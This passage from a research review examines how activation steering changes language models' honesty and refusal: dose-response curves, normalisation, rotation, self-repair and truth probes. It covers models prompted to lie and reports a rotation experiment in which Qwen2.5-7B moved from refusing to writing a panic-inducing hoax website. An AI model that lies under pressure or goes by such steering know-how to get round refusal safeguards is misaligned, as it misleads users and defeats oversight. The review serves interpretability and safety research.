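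### When a prompt pushes hard toward lying

The formula from Bigelow and colleagues predicts that evidence for lying lowers the log-odds of an honest answer and that a larger steering coefficient can offset this. They did not test honesty, but they observed this kind of offset with personas. When they steered against a persona, the model needed more examples before adopting it.

Suppose the log-odds of an honest answer start at 2, each unit of the coefficient adds 1.5, and N examples of lying in the prompt subtract the square root of N. The table shows the rate of honest answers.

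| Lying examples in the prompt | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 82% | 95% | 99% |
| 16 | 12% | 38% | 73% | 92% |
| 64 | 0.2% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

With 64 examples, the first two units of steering seem to have almost no effect, although they add as much to the log-odds as they do in the other rows. The model would reach 50% at a coefficient of 4. If its text became incoherent above 3, the highest usable rate would be 18%, and an experimenter might conclude that the vector does not work against strong pressure to lie. Under the formula, the rate stays low because the log-odds start so low. An instruction or an incentive to lie could plausibly act as examples do, but that is an extension of the theory.

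Changing the prompt would then move the dose-response curve sideways without changing its height. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, tested a similar idea by steering refusal in ordinary chat and in an agent setting, where the model uses tools over several turns. In the agent setting, the dose that produced half of the full effect rose from 4.8 to 5.9 in Llama-3.1-8B and fell to 62% of its chat value in Gemma-3-12B. In all five curves of the main comparison, a sideways shift fitted the difference between the two settings better than a change in height did.

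The theory's exact form fit the data less well. A pure sideways shift would move every part of a curve by the same distance, but in three of the five cases the lower and upper parts moved by different distances. The logistic curve was the best-fitting S-shape in only one of the five. In one test on OLMo-2-7B, Pinto also found an agent response that no rising S-curve can describe. It was almost complete at a dose of 30 and absent at 43, after the text had lost coherence. A coefficient that works in chat may therefore be too weak or too strong for an agent, depending on the model.

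### Where the straight line ends

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how the log-odds behave beyond the range where they rise steadily. They gave Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B matched pairs of answers, one displaying a concept and the other its opposite. They measured the model's preference by the log-odds of the first answer against the second, and its ability to produce a valid answer at all, which they call utility, by the combined probability of both.

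Preference changed linearly with the steering coefficient when the coefficient was small, then curved and flattened as it grew. Utility was highest near a coefficient of zero and declined in both directions. Xu and colleagues explain both patterns by supposing that normal activations occupy a limited region, and that later layers decode activations less reliably the farther steering pushes them out of it. Their equations, which include this loss of reliability, fit the curves closely.

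The large-coefficient limit predicts the same flattening without assuming that activations have left a normal region, because the log-odds between any two answers approach fixed values when the logits do. The shape of the curves therefore does not confirm that assumption. The measure of utility is also narrow, because a model that gave a valid answer in different words would score as if it had lost ability.

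Luikham's results on fabrication fit this pattern only in part. If we treat the deception scores as percentages, three successive increases of 0.5 in the coefficient raised the log-odds of honesty by 1.6, 3.3 and 0.1. The small third gain is consistent with a curve that has flattened. But the second gain was twice the first, whereas a constant effect per unit would make them equal, and Xu and colleagues' pattern does not predict the doubling either. However, the scores are averages over prompts with different starting points, so they may not show how steering affects any single prompt.

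### How far the theories cover honesty

In the toy network, a vector makes the same words more likely after every prompt, because each token has a single value of M. But whether a word is an honest answer depends on the question. "Canberra" is honest if the question is about the capital of Australia and false if it is about the capital of France. If the theory applied literally, an honesty vector could not have produced the gains that Huan and colleagues measured on simple factual questions, since the answers differ from question to question.

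Successful honesty steering must therefore work through something the toy network lacks. This is most likely the computation in later layers, which can combine the shift with the request in the prompt and the information stored in the model. Taimeskhanov and colleagues represent this computation as a single term in their equation for real transformers, but they prove only that the term stays bounded. Their S-shaped curve may still describe how honesty responds to steering, though their proof gives no reason to expect this.

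Their own results for lying illustrate the gap. At a coefficient of 200, the most probable next tokens under the "lying" vector included "absurd", "ridiculous", "thieves" and "truth". These words are associated with lying, but saying them is not a lie. The first two probably reflect the training texts, in which Gemma was instructed to demonstrate lying with clearly false statements, such as claims of impossible events. The vector may therefore represent absurd claims more than an intent to deceive. The output at such a large coefficient also mostly reflects the vector's direction, so the list is weak evidence of how a moderate coefficient changes an answer.

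The Bayesian account applies better to honesty because it does not define concepts as sets of words. Bigelow and colleagues' personas called for "yes" on half of the statements and "no" on the other half, so a vector that favoured one word would have had no effect on average. Steering changed the model's answer depending on the statement, which an honesty vector must also do.

Unlike a test of honesty, a persona test asks the model to agree or disagree with statements about itself, and it involves no fact that the model knows and might hide. The formula also sorts behaviour into only two categories, with a concept either present or absent, but a response that isn't a lie may be an evasion, a refusal or an admission that leaves out the worst part. Bigelow and colleagues list this restriction to binary concepts as a limitation. A vector that lowered the log-odds of lying at a constant rate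 could fit their formula well and still produce mostly evasions.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a toy network that represents truth, using a one-layer transformer with a normalisation step. The network reads texts in which one statement follows another, and it learns a direction that separates true first statements from false ones. Normalisation uses that direction to adjust how confidently the network completes the second statement. A shift along such a direction could favour a different word after each prompt, which the vocabulary theory cannot explain. But the direction tracks whether the text so far is true, and nothing in the network makes its output differ from its prediction, so it does not model lying.

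## Measurements inside the network

The nonlinearity in a dose-response curve can arise anywhere between the layer where an experimenter adds the honesty vector and the final answer. Researchers can look for its source by measuring activations at the layers in between. Normalisation layers alone cause some nonlinearity, because they keep the direction of an activation and discard most of its length.

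### How a dose becomes an angle

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, describe RMSNorm, the normalisation step that the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models use before each block of computation. It divides the activations by their root mean square and then multiplies each entry by a fixed learned weight:

h̄ = h / RMS(h) ⊙ g.

Here g is the list of weights and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Doubling an activation's length doesn't change the result, so the next block responds only to the activation's direction.

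Suppose an activation has length 10 and is at right angles to an honesty vector of length 1. Adding α times the vector changes the activation's length to √(100 + α²) and its cosine similarity with the vector to α / √(100 + α²).

| Dose | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New length | 10 | 11.2 | 14.1 | 22.4 | 41.2 |
| Cosine with the vector | 0 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Total turn | 0° | 27° | 45° | 63° | 76° |
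| Turn per unit since the last dose | – | 5.3° | 3.7° | 1.8° | 0.6° |

The last 20 units turn the activation less than half as far as the first 5. This is internal saturation. The angle approaches 90° in the large-coefficient limit, where the output no longer depends on the prompt.

At moderate doses, however, the saturation is slight. Al Zami and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B tolerated at most 0.3 times the activation norm when they steered every token at one layer. That dose turns an activation perpendicular to the steering vector by 16.7°, compared with 17.2° if the angle kept growing at its initial rate. Normalisation therefore can't explain a ceiling at such doses. It may matter more when experimenters steer many layers at once, because the shifts add up in the residual stream.

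The starting angle also affects the curve. A unit of dose turns an activation most when the activation is perpendicular to the vector. If an activation starts on the dishonest side with a cosine of −0.5, the turn per unit rises from 5.0° to 6.6° before it starts to fall, which makes the curve mildly S-shaped. In Luikham's fabrication test, the second half-unit of the coefficient added twice as much to the log-odds of honesty as the first. For the turning rate to double, the starting cosine would have to be −0.7 or lower, which is implausible for an activation that also represents everything else about the text.

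A large dose also makes it harder for later layers to change the activation's direction. If a later layer adds an output of length 5 at right angles, it turns an activation of length 10 by 27°, but one of length 41 by only 7°.

### Rotation as another way to set the dose

The next block uses only the activation's direction, so an experimenter can rotate the activation instead of adding a vector, and give the intervention's strength in degrees. Vu and Nguyen define a plane by a behaviour's direction and a second direction. They rotate the part of each activation in that plane to a chosen angle, keeping the rest of the activation and the activation's overall length unchanged.

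Each equal step of rotation requires a larger step of addition than the one before. Turning the perpendicular activation of norm 10 by 15° takes a dose of 2.7. Turning it by 30°, 45°, 60° and 75° takes doses of 5.8, 10, 17.3 and 37.3, and no dose is large enough to reach 90°. Vu and Nguyen found that activation norms grow with depth in Qwen2.5-7B, so adding a vector with a fixed coefficient turns later activations less, while rotating by a fixed angle turns activations equally at every layer.

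Rotation can reach directions that addition can't, because adding a vector always turns an activation by less than 180°. In one example, Vu and Nguyen asked Qwen2.5-7B to create a hoax website that would cause panic. At 20° the model refused. At 100° it offered only to describe a fictional example, and at 200° it began to write the site. At 300° it declined again but suggested a website about spotting misinformation. A full 360° turn returns the activation to its starting point, so any effect of rotation must eventually reverse, and a peak in a rotation curve is not evidence of collapse.

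Vu and Nguyen steered refusal and emotion rather than honesty, in models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. Stating the dose as an angle doesn't remove every difference between layers, since *Look Before You Steer* found such differences even when doses were proportional to the activation norm.

### Angle and length tested separately

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested whether the length of an activation matters as well as its direction. They used seven models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and four datasets: TruthfulQA, two sets of film reviews and a set of online comments labelled for toxicity.

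They first trained classifiers on three versions of the activations: the full vectors, the vectors scaled to length 1, and their original lengths alone. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on TruthfulQA, where guessing would give about 50%.

| Model | Complete | Direction only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 73.6% | 74.0% | 56.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.4% | 80.6% | 51.5% |
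| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.6% | 81.1% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 86.0% | 85.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 66.2% | 66.5% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.1% | 70.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 57.6% | 58.4% | 51.7% |

Removing the vectors' length lowered the linear classifier's score by at most half a point, and results were similar on the other datasets. For these concepts, nearly all the information a linear classifier can use is in the vectors' direction. TruthfulQA measures factual accuracy, so the result may not hold for honesty.

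An activation's length (its norm) still affects the dose, because it determines how far a fixed addition turns the activation. On TruthfulQA prompts, norms varied by 5% to 9% around their average in the Llama and Qwen models, but by 51% in Gemma. If Gemma's average norm were 10, activations with norms of 5 and 15 would be common. A coefficient that added a vector of length 5 would turn the first by 45° and the second by 18°.

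Aparin and Gaintseva then compared six steering rules, using the same concept direction for all of them.

| Rule | Keeps each token's length | Gives every token the same final cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed vector | no | no |
| Add a fixed vector, then restore the length | yes | no |
| Add whatever each token needs to reach a target cosine | no | yes |
| Rotate each token to a target cosine | yes | yes |
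| Rotate each token by a fixed angle | yes | no |
| Rotate to a target cosine, then rescale the length | no | yes |

To reach a target cosine γ by addition, a token of length r that starts at cosine c needs the coefficient

α = r(γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c).

With r = 10 and c = 0, targets of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 take coefficients of 1.0, 3.1, 5.8 and 9.8.

The last of the six rules isolates the effect of length. The next table compares rotation at the original length with rotation followed by a 20% increase in length. The task score is the average change across datasets in percentage points, and perplexity is a multiple of the unsteered value.

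| Target cosine | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task score, original length | +1.6 | +6.0 | +6.7 | +3.5 |
| Task score, 20% longer | +0.8 | +6.0 | +7.3 | +4.8 |
| Perplexity, original length | 1.1 | 1.7 | 8.0 | 152 |
| Perplexity, 20% longer | 1.1 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 84 |

At a target cosine of 0.7, the extra length cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8. This reduction has little practical value, because a model whose perplexity is 84 times normal has lost most of its ability to predict text. The more useful finding is that raising the target from 0.3 to 0.5 at the original length added less than one point to the task score, while perplexity rose almost fivefold. Reaching a cosine of 0.3 from a perpendicular start takes a dose of about 0.3 times the norm, close to the limit that Al Zami and colleagues found for role-play.

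These task scores mix truthfulness with sentiment and toxicity, so they don't show how much steering improved truthfulness. The side effects on TruthfulQA followed the general pattern. At high target cosines, rotation at the original length raised perplexity sharply, while the matched addition raised it much less.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room to represent the rest of the text alongside the steered concept. This explanation doesn't fit well with RMSNorm, which rescales the activation so that the next block receives the same input at either length. The extra length changes only the relative weight of later blocks' outputs in the running sum. If those blocks produce poor outputs when given an unusual direction, a longer activation would dilute those outputs.

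The evidence on length is also mixed. Restoring the activations' original length after a fixed addition made little difference. At high doses, rotating every token's activation by a fixed angle did much more damage than a fixed addition with restored length, although both methods preserved length and reached the same average cosine. How the change is distributed across tokens must therefore matter too. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token of a prompt can have a far longer activation than the others. A fixed addition barely turns that activation, whereas a fixed rotation turns it as far as the rest, which could account for some of the damage.

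Another test kept the activation's length and its cosine with the concept direction constant, but rotated the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians (about 11°). Perplexity rose by just over a fifth. A noisy honesty vector could therefore harm the text more than a clean one, even if both produced the same cosine with the true honesty direction.

### Small shifts that later layers absorb

Some experiments suggest that small changes to a model's activations have little effect on its output. In early work published in 2024, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted that real activations would be robust to small perturbations. If so, a plot of the change in output against the size of the perturbation should have a flat stretch, called an activation plateau.

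Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for plateaus by blending the activations of two prompts. The prompts in each pair differed only in their last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They recorded the last token's activations after the first layer, A for the first prompt and B for the second. They then ran the first prompt with A + α(B − A) in place of A, for 50 values of α between 0 and 1, and measured how far the final activations moved.

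When the two prompts had different likely continuations, the output hardly changed at first, jumped near the middle of the blend, and then hardly changed again. The output changed at a nearly constant rate when the prompts had similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". Janiak and colleagues describe the flat stretches as stable regions with sharp boundaries. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and after longer training, and there was almost no jump in models with random weights. They saw similar results in several model families but not in Gemma.

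If an honesty vector had to push activations across such a boundary, weak steering would have no effect and slightly stronger steering would abruptly change the answer. Averaging over prompts with boundaries at different distances would turn these jumps into a gradual curve. But Janiak and colleagues blended activations after the first layer, much earlier than most honesty steering, and the jump was gentler when they blended after layer 7. Their blends also ended at an activation produced by a real input, which steering may not do.

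*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many simpler parts. It reports that these activations lacked the plateaus found around real ones, where small changes have little effect on the model's output. A steered activation is artificial too, so the model may respond little to a first small push but more readily to further ones.

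Other researchers have tracked how the effect of steering changes through the network. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), the steered activations became more similar to the unsteered ones at each later layer, and the shift along the injected vector shrank exponentially. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering a single layer with a classifier's weights didn't change the model's behaviour, and that the effect disappeared from the activations within a few layers. When the researchers steered a range of layers instead, the effect lasted to the output. This might help explain why, in most of their models, Góral and colleagues got more honesty from a schedule spread over many layers than from steering one layer.

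Shrinkage across layers bends a dose-response curve only if the share of the shift that survives depends on the dose. If each layer removed 10% of the shift at every dose, 35% would remain after ten layers, and the curve would stretch along the dose axis without changing shape. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) found that the surviving share does depend on the dose in diffusion language models, which write by refining a whole passage over many steps. The experimenters steered layer 6 to change the model's internal estimate of how far the refinement had progressed. Later layers corrected most of the change, but a discrepancy persisted when the experimenters steered toward an extreme value.

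These measurements can also miss a shift that fades along the original vector but continues in other directions. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a separate vector at each layer to improve a model's reasoning, and steering at different layers produced similar improvements. The shift from an early vector soon became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for later layers. A researcher who measured the shift only along those later vectors would have concluded that it had vanished, even though the intervention had succeeded.

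Not every measurement shows a threshold. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered layer 16 and compared the resulting activations with a reference dataset at layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 31. At every layer, the difference changed smoothly with the coefficient, roughly as a parabola, and the minimum fell at a similar coefficient. This is some evidence against sudden jumps, but the paper compared whole distributions of activations, so jumps that happen at different coefficients for different prompts could average out.

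*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) includes a useful control. It steers with function vectors, which carry a task such as finding antonyms, and measures how far a correct set of examples moves the activations compared with a shuffled set. The experimenters then add the vector at that size as well as at its usual size. A similar control for honesty would compare the push with the change that an honest instruction makes on the same prompt. Herbster and colleagues needed a push of about five gaps with the fixed rule on Qwen. An honest instruction doesn't need such a large push, perhaps because it changes activations at many layers and in many directions at once.

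### Self-repair and resistance to steering

Models can also compensate for damage, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed the output of one attention layer at a time while a model recalled facts, and found that another layer often made up for part of the loss.

Part of this effect comes from normalisation. Removing a component can shorten the running sum, and the final normalisation step then scales up whatever remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) confirmed this in a small model, Pythia-160M, by removing an attention head in the last layer. Because of that model's design, only the normalisation step could respond to the removal. Adding a long vector instead makes normalisation scale down everything else in the activation.

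*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) comes closest to the subject of honesty, because it studies a model's verdict on whether a statement is true or false. It concludes that self-repair occurs because some components normally oppose others, and removing one side of such a pair also removes the opposition. On this account, self-repair is not an active response to damage. The compensation was roughly linear in the size of the intervention, and the researchers could predict its slope from how well the direction one component writes matches the direction the other reads.

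If later components opposed honesty steering in the same way, the dose-response curve would become shallower but not level off. For example, if they cancelled 40% of each unit of dose, every unit would still have 60% of its original effect. The study covers one task and a single answer token, and a true-or-false verdict tests factual accuracy, so the linear relationship may not hold for open-ended honest replies.

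Some models also resist steering in the text they write. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, and steered every generated token toward an unrelated topic. In one reply, Llama-3.3-70B began by discussing body positions, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability while the steering continued. The judge scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75, although the second still contained a reference to optics.

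Llama-3.3-70B made such a restart and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered replies. Four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. None of the 7,892 unsteered replies contained a restart. Most of the steering vectors came from sparse autoencoders, but contrastive vectors computed from Wikipedia text gave a similar rate of 3.6%.

Resistance depended on steering strength. The researchers defined a threshold for each vector as the strength at which first attempts scored 30 out of 100 on average, then tested ten strengths around it. Successful restarts were most common slightly below the threshold. Weaker steering gave the model little to correct, and stronger steering made the text repetitive. The resistance could cause a dip in the middle of a dose-response curve, but the rate of successful restarts peaked at only 1.0% in these tests. This was lower than in the main test because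 the same boost worked poorly for some vectors.

McKenzie and colleagues also tested what triggers the restart by giving the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic reply and letting it continue. The model tried to correct itself 7.0% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those attempts succeeded. With steering, it tried 2% to 3% of the time, and about 50% of the attempts succeeded. Off-topic text in its own reply can therefore be enough to make the model start over, and steering makes recovery harder.

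Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. In 447 cases, the researchers compared the relevance of three kinds of text written under steering. Text with nothing before it scored 8.7, text after an on-topic passage of matched length scored 30.4, and text after a real correction scored 54.5. On-topic context accounts for about half of the recovery. The rest could come from the particular wording of the correction or from some internal resistance.

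McKenzie and colleagues did not test honesty and list it as an open question. A model instructed to lie might treat a truthful sentence as its mistake and return to the lie. If 3.8% of honest replies reversed in this way, the rate of honest answers would fall by only about four percentage points, too little to explain why Huan and colleagues' model was honest only 60% of the time. The 3.8% would not include recoveries without an explicit restart, so the total could be higher. However, in Herbster and colleagues' five-turn conversations, honesty stayed close to the honest baseline throughout, even though the steered model could read its earlier admissions.

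### One vector for four tasks

Most work on steering strength assumes that a larger coefficient produces more of the same behaviour. This assumption is part of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions in activation space, that a concept intensifies with distance along its direction, and that adding two directions combines their concepts.

Hewitt built a counterexample to each part. The counterexample for intensity is the vector mentioned earlier, which at each of four coefficients steers the model toward a different task and not toward the other three. One of the tasks was to write replies with a negative tone. For addition, Hewitt trained one vector for each of two tasks, and the sum of the vectors steered the model toward an unrelated third task.

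With normalisation, adding larger multiples of one vector moves an activation along a single arc, which spans at most 90° if the activation starts at right angles to the vector. The four-task result is more striking because it shows that four different behaviours can lie along one such short arc.

One objection is that these vectors are unnatural, because Hewitt trained them to produce this behaviour, whereas a difference of means comes from the activations of real text. Hewitt replies that an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and that vectors trained by gradient descent often steer better with fewer side effects. Anyone making the objection would need to define naturalness formally and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt accepts that such a definition may exist, and that some directions may behave linearly.

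The reply answers the argument about principle better than the practical one. The experiments show that linearity is not guaranteed, because a model can respond to a larger dose of one vector with an entirely different behaviour. They don't show how often this happens with vectors that nobody trained to produce it. In several sweeps with contrastive honesty vectors, honesty rose steadily across the tested coefficients, and where it fell, incoherent text was often a plausible cause. Still, a curve measured up to a coefficient of 1 is weak evidence of what happens at 2.

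### Why vectors with equal alignment can differ

Less artificial vectors can also have irregular effects. Tan and colleagues found that the same vector could shift a model's behavior in the intended direction on some prompts and in the opposite direction on others. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still treat concepts as directions but don't assume that independent concepts are perpendicular. A space with d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap, and steering toward one concept also affects others.

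For each prompt, they define an axis that runs from the original activation to one that gives a fluent answer expressing the concept. A steering vector computed from many examples rarely lies exactly along this axis, and its sideways part falls mostly in a plane at right angles to the axis. Under the hypothesis, the effect of this part depends on its direction within the plane. In some sectors it mainly reinforces the target concept, while in others it mainly promotes competing concepts, which delay or suppress the target.

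Suppose two vectors of length 1 both have a cosine of 0.8 with the axis. At a dose of 10, each moves the activation 8 units along the axis and 6 units at right angles to it. If the sideways movement of one is into a helpful sector and that of the other is into a harmful one, only the first may change the answer. Doubling the dose doubles both distances, to 16 and 12 units, but leaves the direction the same, so a vector in a harmful sector stays there. Some prompts would therefore have a very high flip dose, or none at all, which would keep the average rate of honest answers below 100%.

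Gao and colleagues prove that, within their model, a researcher can estimate the size of the sideways part but cannot infer which sectors are helpful, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same overall difference between two activations but have opposite sectors. They suggest that this is why measures such as the separation between examples predict average steerability inconsistently and individual outcomes poorly. They found the predicted structure in experiments on 100 concepts with several models and steering methods.

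The account is hard to use in advance because the axis ends at an activation that already expresses the concept. For honesty, researchers can partly solve this by running the same prompt with an instruction to be honest and using the resulting activation as the end of the axis. They could then rotate the sideways part of the vector around the axis without changing its size. If the hypothesis is right, the model should become honest over one range of angles and stay dishonest over another.

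### Directions that can be read but do not steer

A vector may also fail because it tracks truth without controlling what the model says. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (November 2026) asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models said that 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed at that time were true, compared with 3% to 6% without it. Truth probes, which are linear classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, also shifted toward "true" on these falsehoods.

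Ghosh then removed the truth directions from the activations to see whether the answers depended on them. The persona's effect fell by only 0% to 13%. For example, if a persona raised the share of accepted falsehoods from 5% to 60%, reducing that effect by 13% would leave the share at about 53%. A second probe, trained at the position where the answer appears, correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Results were similar when the models wrote full sentences. Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less sure of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes.

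In *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had already used truth probes to test whether role-play, with Aristotle as an example, changes only what a model says or also what it represents as true. Ghosh's results suggest that a model's answer can depend on something other than the truth signal a probe detects, even when that signal changes with the persona.

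A model playing a scholar from 1500 isn't lying, since the user asked for the role, but the same separation could affect honesty vectors. It might explain why Bajwa and Poesio's vectors, built from bare factual statements, did not make the model's own replies more honest. Contrasting an honest instruction with a dishonest one may work better because it captures the decision about what to say, as well as any difference in what the model represents as true. Even a vector computed from a model's own honest and deceptive replies can fail to steer, as Glover's did at most of the layers where it could detect deception.

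However, removing a direction tests whether an answer depends on it, while adding one tests whether it is enough to change the answer. Other parts of the network may also compensate for a removed direction. A truth direction could therefore fail Ghosh's test and still steer a model toward honesty when added at a high enough strength. Testing this would require adding Ghosh's truth directions at a range of strengths and comparing their effects with those of random vectors of the same length.
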